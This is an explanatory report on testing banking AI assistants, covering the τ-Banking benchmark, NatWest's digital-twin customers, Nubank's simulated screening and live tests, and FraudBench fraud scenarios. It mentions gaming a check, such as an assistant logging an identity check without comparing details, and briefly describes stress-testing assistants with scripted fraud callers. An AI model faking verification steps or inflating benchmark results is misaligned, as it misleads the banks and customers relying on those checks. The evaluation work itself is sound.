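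Rho-Bank requires two matching details out of four before an assistant may look at a customer's records or change them. The assistant looks the customer up, logs the identity check, finds and unlocks the tool for freezing cards, and uses it twice. It then notices a Silver Rewards credit card in the records and asks whether that was in the wallet too. The customer had forgotten about the card but confirms it was there, so the assistant orders a replacement.

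The customer next reports that the wallet is definitely gone and asks for new debit cards. Of the two accounts, only the Light Green Account requires a 48-hour wait between cancelling a card and ordering another. The customer chooses to cancel both cards at once. The assistant does so and orders a new card for the Bluest Account only. When the customer says this card has arrived, the assistant activates it.

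By the end, the database should contain two cancelled debit cards, one active replacement and a credit card on order. An assistant that never asked about the credit card would leave a lost card active, although the customer would have no complaint at the time. An assistant that ordered both debit cards immediately would break the 48-hour rule. Both mistakes change the final records, so the outcome check can catch them without anybody reading the conversation.

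Logging the identity check also records a step of the process in the database. If the assistant skips the log entry, the entry will be missing from the final database. But if the assistant writes the entry without comparing the customer's details, the final database will be the same as if it had compared them.

### Why success four times in a row is a separate measure

Customers with the same problem should get the same result, so τ-bench has assistants repeat each task. Its main measure is pass^k, the probability that the assistant succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent attempts. If the suite has *m* tasks and the assistant's chances of success on them are *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, then

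pass^k = (*p*₁^*k* + *p*₂^*k* + … + *p*ₘ^*k*) / *m*.

The 97 tasks in τ-Banking require an average of 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents each, and the longest takes 33 calls. GPT-5.2 achieved the best pass^1, the ordinary success rate, at 25.52%. It used command-line tools to search the documents, and its pass^4 with them was 9.28%. The same model achieved the best pass^4, 13.40%, with a search tool that finds documents by similarity of meaning. Its pass^1 with that tool was 24.74%.

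If all tasks were equally hard, a pass^1 of 24.74% would imply a pass^4 of 0.2474^4, or about 0.4%, as would the best pass^1 of 25.52%. The actual figure is more than thirty times as high because the assistant's successes are concentrated in certain tasks. In the extreme case, an assistant that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^1 and a pass^4 of 50%.

The published scores show how the successes were distributed across tasks. Each task had four attempts, so a pass^4 of 13.40% means that 13 of the 97 tasks succeeded every time. A task with three successes counts as a quarter of a task in pass^3, because only one of the four possible sets of three attempts contains no failure. The pass^3 of 14.43% equals 14 tasks, one more than the 13 that always succeeded, so four tasks must have succeeded exactly three times. The numbers of tasks with two, one and no successes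 can be calculated in the same way from pass^2 and pass^1.

| Successes in four attempts | Actual number of tasks | Expected number if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 31 |
| 1 | 14 | 41 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.4 |

Based on this table, a bank could let the assistant handle requests like the 13 reliable ones and send those like the 57 failures to its staff. The 27 tasks in between are dangerous because a single test run would make some of them look safe. Weaker models consistently fail even more tasks. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran Mistral Large four times on each task, and it never solved 84 of the 97.

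Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave the assistants exactly the documents they needed, the best pass^1 rose to 39.69%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, whose pass^4 was 26.80%. Models that could take in the entire collection at once scored at most about 12% when given all of it. With no documents, the average was around 2%, above zero partly because two tasks test whether an assistant refrains from making up information that the bank does not have.

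The researchers also used language models to explain the failures and sort them into groups. In about 23% of failures, the assistant searched poorly or made an unfounded assumption. When one customer asked which account has the highest referral bonus, many assistants recommended credit cards without asking what kind of account the customer meant. Another 14.5% involved products that affect one another, such as a credit card that raises the interest on a savings account but still leaves it below what a better savings account would have paid. In about 5%, the assistant did things in the wrong order, and in about 4% it accepted a claim that it should have checked. One customer claimed that the bank had approved several disputes, and many assistants paid out the credits while the disputes were still under review.

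Comparing databases doesn't measure how long a conversation takes. With command-line search, GPT-5.2's conversations lasted 26 minutes on average, and the median wait for a reply was over three minutes. Claude 4.5 Opus had nearly the same success rate with three-minute conversations and a median wait of 21 seconds. A customer reporting a stolen card would probably phone the bank rather than wait for GPT-5.2 to finish. But Claude's conversations cost $4.36 each in model fees, or about $1,700 for four runs of the full suite, and most banks would want to repeat the tests for every new version of their assistant.

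### Scores in December 2026

The best published score has roughly doubled since March. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the suite on new models under the name τ³-Banking. As of 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The firm runs each task five times, for a total of 485 conversations, so the gap between first and third place is about four conversations, which is too small to show that one model is better.

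Sierra published its own update some months after the launch, in which GPT-5.5 ranked first. Each model could choose among three ways of searching. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the rows below do not form a single trend.

| Source | Version of the suite | Simulated customer | Search methods | Best model | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, March 2026 | Original | GPT-5.2 | Command line | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
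| Sierra, later in 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Keywords, similarity of meaning or command line | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | 1.0.1 | GPT-5.4 Mini | Keywords and exact text | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not reported |

Artificial Analysis also ends any conversation after 200 steps, including the customer's messages. Repairs to the suite may explain part of the increase. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched on 6 August to version 1.0.1, which has updated tasks and a grader that no longer wrongly fails some assistants that recover from a mistake, so earlier scores are not directly comparable. Even on the new version, a capable model can score far below the leaders. Tablan and colleagues measured 24.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 at medium reasoning effort, using keyword search and with GPT-5.2 playing the customer.

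In September, Artificial Analysis dropped τ-Banking from its overall index of model intelligence in favour of a broader test of business software. The new test's tasks are private, which the firm prefers because private tasks are harder to game. Anyone, including companies that train models, can read τ-Banking's tasks and their solutions.

An experiment by Tablan and colleagues suggests how much this could help. They sell memory software for AI systems, and had it store lessons from the correct sequence of actions whenever Claude Sonnet 5 failed a task. Over four attempts, the average success rate was 39.7%, compared with 24.8% without the memory. That is a good result for a product that learns from its mistakes, but it also gives a bank choosing a model by its score a reason to keep its own test cases private.

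### What an invented bank cannot test

A score on τ-Banking helps a bank choose a model, but the bank still has to test its own assistant. Rho-Bank's products and rules are fictional, including the 48-hour wait for a new debit card, so the score does not show whether an assistant can correctly apply Malaysia's RM250 threshold. The score also does not predict how many customers an assistant would fail, because the researchers did not choose tasks in proportion to how often customers ask for them. If most customers only want to check a balance, an assistant that fails half of τ-Banking may still serve most of them well.

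Rho-Bank's documents are also more consistent than a real bank's. The construction method defines each product separately and connects products only when a task requires it, which Shi and colleagues consider an advantage because it prevents accidental conflicts. A real bank's documents come from many departments over many years, and some probably contradict each other. An assistant that relies on the first document it finds could do well at Rho-Bank and badly at a bank that still has last year's fee table online.

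The customers are simplified too. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated customers do not vary in expertise as real people do and, unlike some of Ryt Bank's customers, do not use dialect, ungrammatical sentences or ambiguous wording.

Finally, a database comparison misses errors that leave no record. If an assistant quotes the wrong fee for a foreign payment and the customer decides against it, the accounts are still correct. All but one of the 97 tasks rely on automatic checks without a model judge. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) describes a suite of 555 business tasks in which testers can also check the assistant's reply, the order of its actions and a list of records that must not change. An assistant must pass every check that a task specifies, and the 16 systems in the study did so in 64% to 84% of tasks.

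A bank can avoid some of these limits by replacing the invented bank with a model of itself. Because it already has the documents, it would do the first two stages in reverse, extracting a table of products, fees and rules from what its departments have written. This would reveal any documents that give different values for the same fee before an assistant reads them. The bank would also need a test copy of its account system with invented customers, so that an assistant can freeze cards and move money without affecting real accounts. It could then reuse the table and the test system for other kinds of test, as FraudBench, a set of fraud cases, reuses Rho-Bank.

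## Simulated customers built from a bank's own records, and how their verdicts held up in live service

τ-Banking had to invent its customers, but a bank has years of calls and chats that show what its customers ask and how they say it. Simulated customers built from those records let the bank test an assistant on the problems people bring, in roughly the same proportions. The records also contain situations that a test writer would not think of.

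These simulated customers can be useful without being perfect copies of real ones. Balog and Zhai (2023), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, hold that a simulator should ultimately be judged by how well it predicts a system's performance with real users. A bank choosing between two versions of its assistant only needs the simulation to rank the better one higher. Mistakes do fairly little harm if a small live test follows. A bad version that passes the simulation reaches a few customers for a few days, and if a good one fails, the bank loses some work. Without a simulation, the bank would have to try every idea on customers or try far fewer ideas.

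Two banks published accounts of this approach in 2026. NatWest, in Britain, built simulated customers from individual phone calls, and Nubank, a digital bank in Brazil with more than 100 million users, compared its simulations with live service.

### From a phone call to a digital twin

When a customer reports a payment that looks wrong, NatWest has to decide which specialist team should handle it. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks the customer questions and then classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. Roughly, a case is fraud if somebody who stole the card details made the payment, a scam if a criminal talked the customer into making it, and a dispute if the customer disagrees with a shop over a genuine purchase. The assistant would replace a phone menu and manual sorting, which often send people to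 the wrong team.

The bank had no labelled chats to test the assistant on, so it followed four steps to combine transcripts of phone calls with records of each case's outcome.

1. The team links the transcript of a call to the bank's record of the same case. The recorded outcome supplies the reference answer.
2. Software combines the transcript, the customer's attributes and the details of the transaction into instructions for a language model.
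3. The model plays that customer in a typed conversation with the assistant and replies to whatever the assistant asks. Atreya and colleagues call this simulated customer a digital twin.
4. The team compares the assistant's classification with the recorded outcome.

The transcript gives the twin its story and its way of speaking. The transaction details presumably help the twin answer when the assistant asks something the staff member on the phone never did, such as the exact date of a payment.

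However, the transcript also includes the customer's answers to the staff's questions. For example, a customer might reveal only after several questions that a caller claiming to be from the bank had told them to move their savings, which makes the case a scam. A twin given the whole transcript might mention this in its first message, and then the test would no longer measure whether the assistant can ask the right question. Atreya and colleagues report that the twins' messages resembled real customers' messages in fidelity tests, but they give no figures and do not mention a check for early disclosure.

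Digital twins also raise the privacy problem that Vanguard encountered in its generated investor calls. Each twin repeats a real customer's private facts by design, so a bank has to protect its test suite as carefully as its customers' files.

### NatWest's results

NatWest ran about 3,000 cases based on transcripts and compared five language models with the old phone menu.

| Model behind the assistant | Gain in accuracy over the phone menu | 95% confidence interval |
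|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 20.0% | 16.0 to 23.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.3% | 17.5 to 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.7% | 26.5 to 33.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.4% | 24.8 to 31.4 |
| GPT-5 (preliminary) | 30.6% | 27.1 to 33.9 |

All five did clearly better than the menu, but the intervals of the best three overlap too much to tell which is best. The interval for GPT-4.1 is oddly lopsided, which may be a misprint.

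Atreya and colleagues publish no absolute accuracies and do not say whether the gains are percentage points or percentages of the old accuracy. If the phone menu was right half the time, GPT-5 would be right 80.6% of the time on the first reading and 65.3% on the second, so the bank would send 19 or 35 of every hundred customers to the wrong team. The overall figure also combines mistakes that differ greatly in severity. Treating a scam as a dispute with a shop could use up the time in which the bank might still have recovered the money, while the opposite mistake mostly wastes a specialist's time.

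Experts from the bank also tested the assistant over three rounds, playing customers through a web page. They answered yes or no to ten questions about each conversation, including whether the assistant followed the bank's guidelines and the regulator's policies, got its facts right, gave an accurate closing summary, and showed empathy. The average gain in accuracy over the old system was 16.0%, smaller than the gain any of the five models achieved with the twins. The average may include early versions that the team later improved, or the experts may have been harder to classify than the twins.

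Scores on the main questions, including compliance, exceeded a threshold that Atreya and colleagues give as 75–80%. Even a compliance score of 80% would mean that the experts found a breach in one in five conversations.

GPT-4.1 then acted as a judge and answered the same questions. It agreed with the experts in 79% to 92% of cases on compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the summary, and in about 60% on empathy and frustration. The paper's conclusion gives the low end of the first range as 76% instead of 79%, without explaining the difference.

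These percentages include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, is a common way to remove it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the experts and the judge each answered yes 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of conversations by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). An observed agreement of 79% would then give a κ of 0.34, and 92% would give 0.75. Agreement of 60% would be worse than chance. NatWest does not publish the share of yes answers, so readers cannot calculate the actual κ values. The team suggests that people may need to check emotionally sensitive cases.

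Model judges can do better on qualities such as empathy. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), experts at ByteDance and a model judge rated 200 customer-service cases on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores for dialogue quality had a rank correlation of 0.87. A graded scale with written standards may suit empathy better than a yes-or-no verdict.

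NatWest also tested whether the system recognises when to hand a conversation to a person, for example because the customer seems vulnerable. Precision (the share of hand-offs that were right) and recall (the share of necessary hand-offs that were made) both exceeded 90%. With that recall, the assistant could still fail to hand over several in every hundred vulnerable customers.

None of these results come from live service. Atreya and colleagues describe the assistant as deployed, but NatWest described fraud reporting through Cora, the assistant in its app, as still to come in *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* (February 2026). The bank is taking part in the British financial regulator's live AI testing programme, so live results may follow.

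### Nubank's screening procedure

Nubank has published results from live service in *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the bank used simulated customers to decide which versions of an assistant were good enough to try on real ones. Nubank's Card Delivery assistant answered questions about cards that had not arrived. Its replacement, Card Management, handles a wider range of card requests and is the bank's busiest chat assistant in Brazil.

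The simulated customers come from Snowglobe, a product of Guardrails AI, where two of the paper's authors work. Snowglobe starts from a description of the assistant and its tools. A bank can add old conversations, and the software extracts the kinds of request, the customers' writing styles and how common each is. It then creates characters, each with a problem, a style and a plan for the conversation. Unlike NatWest's twins, these characters do not each correspond to one real customer.

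When the assistant calls a tool during a test, the simulator intercepts the call, and the language model playing the customer also makes up the tool's response, in the real tool's format. For example, if the assistant asks where a card is, the model writes the delivery company's answer. Each response has to fit the customer's story and the earlier replies, so a card that was in transit a minute ago is still in transit unless somebody has acted on it.

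This spares the bank from building a test copy of its systems. But there is no database behind the replies, so testers can't compare the final state of the accounts with a correct one, as they can in τ-Banking, and have to rely on model judges. They also learn nothing about faults in the real tools.

The screening procedure has six steps.

1. The team writes down what a change should improve and fixes in advance the result that would justify a live test.
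2. It runs the current version of the assistant against the simulated customers. These conversations are the baseline for the whole round.
3. It makes the change and runs the new version with the same simulator settings, including the same mix of requests.
4. The same judges score both sets of conversations. They look for the intended improvement and for damage elsewhere.
5. A version that meets the criterion becomes eligible for a live test. The team revises the others or reconsiders the idea.
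6. In the live test, some customers get the new version and others the old one. The baseline changes only if the new version wins and takes over.

A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes on average. The team tested five versions of Card Management this way, and a judge decided for each conversation whether the assistant had passed the customer to staff unnecessarily.

| Version | Change | Unnecessary transfers |
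|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 22.4% |
| 2 | Instructions of version 1 revised by hand | 34.0% |
| 3 | Version 1 with a different architecture | 28.8% |
| 4 | Instructions of version 3 revised by hand | 34.0% |
| 5 | Original type of architecture, instructions revised using simulated conversations | 16.0% |

Both manual revisions made the assistant worse, at least in simulation. People who knew the assistant well had presumably expected both to help, so this result is the best example of how screening can be useful to a bank.

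The success of version 5 is less certain. Alcobaça and colleagues used simulated conversations both to improve the instructions and to measure the improvement, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the simulator's quirks. They do not report how many conversations each rate is based on. If there were 250 per version, the number they used to check the simulator, the 6.4-point difference between versions 1 and 5 would have a margin of error of about 6.9 points. They also do not publish the numerical criterion for this round or a comparison of the new judge with people.

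### Teaching the judges what the analysts meant

The judges for Card Delivery came from an earlier Nubank project, and the bank did check those against people. For *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), three analysts labeled real conversations with names and financial details masked. They explained every decision, and the majority label counted as correct. A program then improved each judge's written instructions automatically over about 500 rounds, in which GPT-5.1 read the judge's mistakes alongside the analysts' explanations and proposed new wording. The team measured accuracy on conversations kept out of this process.

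| What the judge looks for | Always choosing the more common label | Short instructions written by hand | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failure to collect the customer's address | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Failure to check delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Replies that are too long | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Before optimisation, the address judge's instructions took about 12 lines, and it penalised the assistant for not asking for an address even when the customer only wanted to track a card or had confirmed the address on file. The optimised instructions take about 80 lines and have the judge check, in order, whether the customer needs a new card, whether it will go out by post, and whether the address is the same as before. The judge checks address details only if the address is new, looking for a street, number,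 city, state and postcode, plus one further detail such as a flat number.

The accuracy figures rest on few cases, though. The analysts labelled 90 conversations for the address judge, and the team kept 30% of them, or 27, for the final test. The judge's 88.9% accuracy therefore means it got 24 right, three more than a judge that always gave the more common answer. A fifth judge, which checks whether the assistant resolved the problem completely, had just as few labels, and Gupta and colleagues report no accuracy for it.

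An inaccurate judge can still help to compare versions. If a judge misclassifies the same share *e* of good and bad conversations, and the true failure rate is *p*, then the measured failure rate is *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*). For the delivery-data judge, *e* is 0.27, so a true difference of 10 points between two versions would appear as 4.6 points. Given enough conversations, the better version would still have the lower measured failure rate. But the comparison could be misleading if the judge errs more often on one version than on the other, for example because one writes in a more confident tone.

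Gupta and colleagues also checked whether different models would reach the same verdicts with the same instructions. On the reissue criterion, κ between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini was 0 with the short instructions, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same label. With the optimised instructions it was 0.745, and between GPT-5 and o3 it was 0.95. Clearer instructions evidently leave less to each model's interpretation. But all seven models in this comparison came from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes. The paper also does not report how often the three analysts agreed.

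### Comparing simulated conversations with real ones

To find out how far they could trust the simulator, Alcobaça and colleagues took 8,000 real conversations with four versions of Card Delivery. They used half to set up the simulation and kept 1,000 per version to compare with 250 simulated ones.

The simulated customers talked far too much.

| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
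| At most 50 words from the customer | 89.0% | 22.4% |
| At least 200 words from the customer | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Median number of words from the customer | 19 | 111 |
| At most two customer messages | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| At least six customer messages | 24.0% | 55.0% |

A quarter of the simulated conversations had exactly eight customer messages, the maximum, so some would probably have gone on longer without a limit. The amount a customer writes matters for testing because a simulated customer who writes 111 words is likely to mention things that the assistant would have to ask a real customer for.

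The assistant may partly cause the length of the conversations, for instance if it keeps asking questions. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) describes a way to separate the assistant's effect from the simulator's. The simulator writes one customer message at each point in a real conversation, and the testers compare it with what the customer wrote there. Nubank's checks compare only whole conversations.

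Alcobaça and colleagues also compared the content of the conversations using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For every version, the average simulated conversation was closer to the average real one than a set of real conversations on other topics was. This is an easy test to pass, and a much simpler simulator that the team had built also passed it. That simulator used one language model given a name, a city, a problem and a tone of voice, and another to answer the tool calls. Snowglobe's conversations were closer to the real ones than the simpler simulator's for two versions, farther away for one and level for the fourth.

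Seven experts then read 100 conversations without knowing which were real. They saw only the text, and the team had first removed superficial differences in format. The experts correctly identified 42 of the 50 real conversations and 35 of the 50 simulated ones, or 77% overall, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

However, realism may matter less than it seems. *SimEval-IR* (2026) studied simulated users of search engines and found only moderate correlations (about 0.2 to 0.4 in strength in its pooled data) between how realistic a simulator was and how well it ranked search systems. For a bank choosing between versions of its assistant, how well a simulator ranks them is more relevant than how realistic it is.

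Nubank's judges scored all the conversations on five criteria. The table shows the average failure rate for each version of Card Delivery.

| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

With real customers, version 4 was best, followed by 3, 1 and 2. Snowglobe gave the same ranking except that it swapped versions 1 and 3, so it ordered five of the six pairs of versions correctly. Kendall's tau, which subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones and divides by the total, is therefore (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Pearson's *r*, the correlation between the scores, is 0.74. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last, and both of its measures were negative, so Snowglobe's extra components probably help.

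Four versions are very few for such a conclusion. They can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of these rankings have at most one swapped pair, so a random ranking would do as well as Snowglobe one time in six. Unrelated scores would produce a correlation of at least 0.74 about 13% of the time. Alcobaça and colleagues resampled their conversations and found version 4 best in 96.69% of the resamples. This shows that more conversations with the same four versions would probably give a similar result, but not how a fifth version would fare.

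The sizes of the differences between versions are more worrying for screening. From version 1 to version 2, the failure rate rose by 2.9 points with real customers and by 22.5 in simulation. From version 1 to version 4, it fell by 11.1 points with real customers but only by 2.8 in simulation, which is about the margin of error. A team using the simulation to compare new versions with version 1 would have greatly overestimated how much worse version 2 was, and might have missed that version 4 was the largest improvement. It would probably have rejected version 3, which did better than version 1 with real customers but slightly worse in simulation.

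Other simulators also have difficulty ranking systems of similar quality. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated user ranked 14 search systems with a tau of 0.65. Among the six systems closest in quality, tau was 0.33 with one year's data and 0.87 with the next year's. Successive versions of one bank's assistant will often be that close in quality.

The ranking check also uses the same judges for real and simulated conversations. If the judges reward something that customers dislike, they will do so in both, and the scores will still agree. Detecting this error requires the customers' own reactions.

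### Two live tests

Nubank measures customers' reactions in two ways. The self-service rate is the share of sessions in which customers finish their business with the assistant without asking for a person. The transactional net promoter score, or tNPS, comes from a short survey after the conversation, and is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. A bank can raise either figure while lowering the other, so the two should be read together. Gupta and colleagues point out that passing every frustrated customer to a person improves satisfaction with the assistant but lowers the self-service rate.

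| Live test | Change in self-service rate (95% interval) | Change in tNPS (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Card Management against Card Delivery | +4.90 points (4.08 to 5.71) | +36.69 points (32.81 to 40.57) |
| Card Management with Qwen3.5 against the previous model | +8.82 points (7.95 to 9.69) | −1.21 points (−3.97 to 1.55) |

The improvements in self-service and the first test's rise in satisfaction are far too large to be due to chance. In the second test, satisfaction may have fallen slightly, and the slowest replies became about 25% faster.

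Before the second test, Nubank ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to find a replacement for GPT-5.2 among open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers. It tried 29 combinations of model, reasoning effort and number format, more than any bank would try on its customers. Nubank also found faults this way, such as a set-up that could not process tool calls.

The choice still required judgement. These are the failure rates in simulation for the old model and for Qwen3.5 with reasoning switched on:

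| Criterion | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the necessary details | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing cards correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Looking up the status of a card | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

Qwen3.5 was worse on a simple average, at 20.9% compared with 17.2%. The team chose it anyway because it rarely failed to collect the necessary details and had competitive results for reissuing cards and completing conversations. The team then revised the instructions to reduce failures in looking up a card's status, but Alcobaça and colleagues do not report how far these fell. The higher self-service rate in live service fits the better score for completed conversations, so in this case the simulation pointed to a real strength, as well as a weakness that the team could work on before customers encountered it.

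### How much of the improvement came from simulation

The large gain in satisfaction in the first live test is weaker evidence for the simulation than it appears. The team had used simulated customers to choose version 5 of Card Management over version 1, but the live test compared Card Management with Card Delivery, an older assistant that handled fewer kinds of request. Customers who wanted something other than a delivery update would probably have preferred the new assistant even if the team had run no simulations. Nobody has published a live comparison of version 5 with version 1.

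Other figures from Nubank suggest that the wider range of requests contributed to the gain. Gupta and colleagues report that Card Delivery's tNPS was 10 points below that of the bank's expert staff, and Card Management's was 1.1 points below. If customers were equally happy with the staff on both kinds of request, Card Management would be about 9 points ahead of Card Delivery, a quarter of the gain in the live test. The rest might come from requests that Card Delivery was never designed to handle, although satisfaction with the staff may also differ between the two kinds. Gupta and colleagues' live gains for Card Management, 38.3 points in tNPS and 4.8 in self-service, are so close to those reported later that they may describe the same launch rather than a second success.

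The second live test is a fairer comparison because the assistant's job stayed the same and mainly the model and its instructions changed, but it is only one case. Neither test included a team that developed an assistant without simulation, so the results cannot show how much simulation helped.

The same gap affects Nubank's claim that simulation made development 4.8 times faster. Ten versions of Card Delivery took 212 days, or 21.2 days each, and five versions of Card Management took 22 days, or 4.4 each. The later team could build on the earlier one's experience and had newer models. It also seems to have taken only version 5 to customers, whereas the Card Delivery versions went live one after another. The number of days per live-tested version was therefore about the same. Customers did benefit from never having to deal with versions 2 and 4.

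Gupta and colleagues compare test scores with satisfaction more broadly, across 11 versions of Card Delivery. The two versions with the largest drop in failures, about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gain in tNPS, 37 points, while one that barely improved in testing gained almost nothing. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. Later versions also had more tools, including one for ordering a new card without staff, which would improve both test scores and tNPS.

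The relation between failure rates and tNPS also differs from one assistant to another. Nubank's debt-management assistant gained 40 points in tNPS while its failures fell by only 3.5 points. Its credit-limit assistant gained only 4.5 points, although two of its failure rates fell by 11 and 15 points. A bank could use these failure rates to rank versions of the same assistant, but not to predict how much happier its customers will be.

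A much larger test of the same kind of inference was discouraging. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) took 67 past marketing experiments from a large online shop and had 1,000 simulated customers, each with the profile of a real participant, react to both versions of each advertisement. The simulation predicted the right direction in 70% of the experiments, but always guessing that the new version was better would have scored 57%. Even repeating the real experiment would have agreed with the original only 69% of the time, because most effects were tiny. The simulated effects were also several times as large as typical real ones. Detecting the effect of a different picture in an advertisement is harder than detecting the effect of a missing tool in an assistant, so the result probably applies more to fine adjustments to an assistant's wording than to faults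 like those Nubank found.

Hut and Masoero corrected much of the exaggeration by first simulating a period in which nothing had changed and comparing the results with what the same customers actually did. In 16 experiments, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold. A bank with old chats could try the same on its own assistant. However, the correction adjusts only the size of an effect, so it cannot fix a simulation that gets the direction wrong.

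Customer satisfaction is also an incomplete measure for a bank. A customer who gets a confident but wrong explanation of a fee may give it full marks and never call again, which raises both tNPS and self-service. Nubank's live results therefore provide little evidence of whether the assistant followed the rules a regulator would ask about. The agreement between simulated and real customers may also be weaker elsewhere, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found when people replaced simulated users.

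The most useful missing evidence is how the versions Nubank rejected would have performed with customers. A bank that releases only the versions that win in simulation cannot learn whether it rejected a good one. It could find out by releasing a few rejected versions to 1% of customers, the share Nubank started with in its live tests of Card Delivery. Versions 2 and 4 of Card Management would have been good candidates because their main fault in simulation was passing customers to a person too often, which takes some staff time but does customers little harm.

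## Hand-written cases for fraud and other hard situations

Simulated customers built from a bank's records raise each kind of problem about as often as real customers do, so hardly any of them are trying to steal money. If one chat in 5,000 were an attempted fraud, a batch of 1,000 simulated chats would contain no fraud attempts about 82% of the time. Yet one successful fraud can cost a bank more than thousands of unnecessary transfers to staff, so it can be worth paying people to write fraud cases one at a time.

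The main advantage of a human author is control over the fact that decides the case. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), which tests whether AI systems follow policies, includes a scenario in which lowering a holding company's stake from 26% to 24% changes the correct action, presumably because the rule starts at 25%. A language model asked for a typical case about company ownership might produce one with a 40% stake, and an assistant that had the threshold slightly wrong would still pass.

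A language model may also leave out the rare situations that cause losses. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service conversations, notes that synthetic data overrepresent probable events at the expense of improbable ones. But this is only a tendency. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting reliably makes models' responses more diverse, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output varies too much. A model can probably write a rare case on request, but someone has to know about the situation to request it.

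Generated cases may also be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. After much work on the instructions, they found that 73% of the generated questions for one test and 89% for the other were valid, at a fraction of the original cost. But GPT-4o scored 84.8 out of 100 on the generated questions for the second test and 61.7 on the human-written ones. Models also ranked in a different order on the generated version of the first test than on the original. The generator was a 2024 model, so the gap may be smaller today, and the tests were not about banking.

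### How FraudBench builds a case

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) contains 150 scenarios in which a simulated caller tries to defraud the invented bank from τ-Banking. Ninety of them cover ten types of fraud, with nine cases each. The other 60 are longer attempts with several steps. Pai and Xian set aside 43 of these, so the published results cover 107 cases: the first 90 and the remaining 17.

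Each case took five steps.

1. The author writes the caller's story, including the goal and what the caller does and does not know.
2. The author creates customer records in which the deciding fact is exact, such as who owns an account or whether a card is locked.
3. The author scripts the simulated caller to keep pursuing the goal.
4. The team runs the case with GPT-5.4 Nano as the caller and checks by hand that the caller really makes the attempt.
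5. A language model renames anything that would give the answer away, such as an account labelled "mule".

The manual check matters because an assistant looks safe if the caller never asks for anything dangerous. Pai and Xian avoided using models such as Claude Fable 5 as the caller because those models often refuse to play a criminal, which would have made every assistant look safer. However, the caller improvises again in each graded run. The researchers plan to check the caller's conduct in those runs automatically, but the published results do not include this check.

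Each case has its own hand-written list of requirements, and the assistant has to meet all of them. The lists have about three requirements on average and 334 in total. Comparing databases is not enough to score these cases, because an assistant that recognises a fraud and one that merely stalls may leave the accounts in the same state. A typical list requires the assistant to recognise the warning sign and never reveal protected details. If the assistant passes the case to staff, it also has to give the right reason, because a wrong one could mislead the person who takes over.

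### When one condition is wrong

Ten of the cases, one for each type of fraud, are single-control cases, in which the request meets every condition except one. In one, the caller asks for a cash machine limit $10 above the maximum. In another, a role change is still within its 48-hour delay. Others involve a customer who has already reached the maximum number of disputes, or a transfer to an account with a different owner.

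These cases make failures easy to diagnose. If an assistant approves the extra $10, the bank knows which rule it missed or misapplied. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the assistant might also refuse a customer who asks for $10 less than the maximum. Only a matching legitimate case can rule that out, and FraudBench does not have any yet. Its requirements help somewhat, since a bare refusal does not meet them, but an assistant that suspected fraud in every call could still do well.

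Other suites include legitimate requests. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a suite with 60 violations and 60 safe cases. A bank could do the same for its own limits with little work, because the case writer only has to change one number and the correct outcome.

### When an earlier message changes the answer

In history-dependent cases, something the customer did or said earlier makes an ordinary request unsafe. For example, a customer asks to move money between two accounts in the same name, which the bank would normally allow. But the customer has already admitted that the money is someone else's payroll. An assistant that checks only the latest request will find that the owners match and make the transfer.

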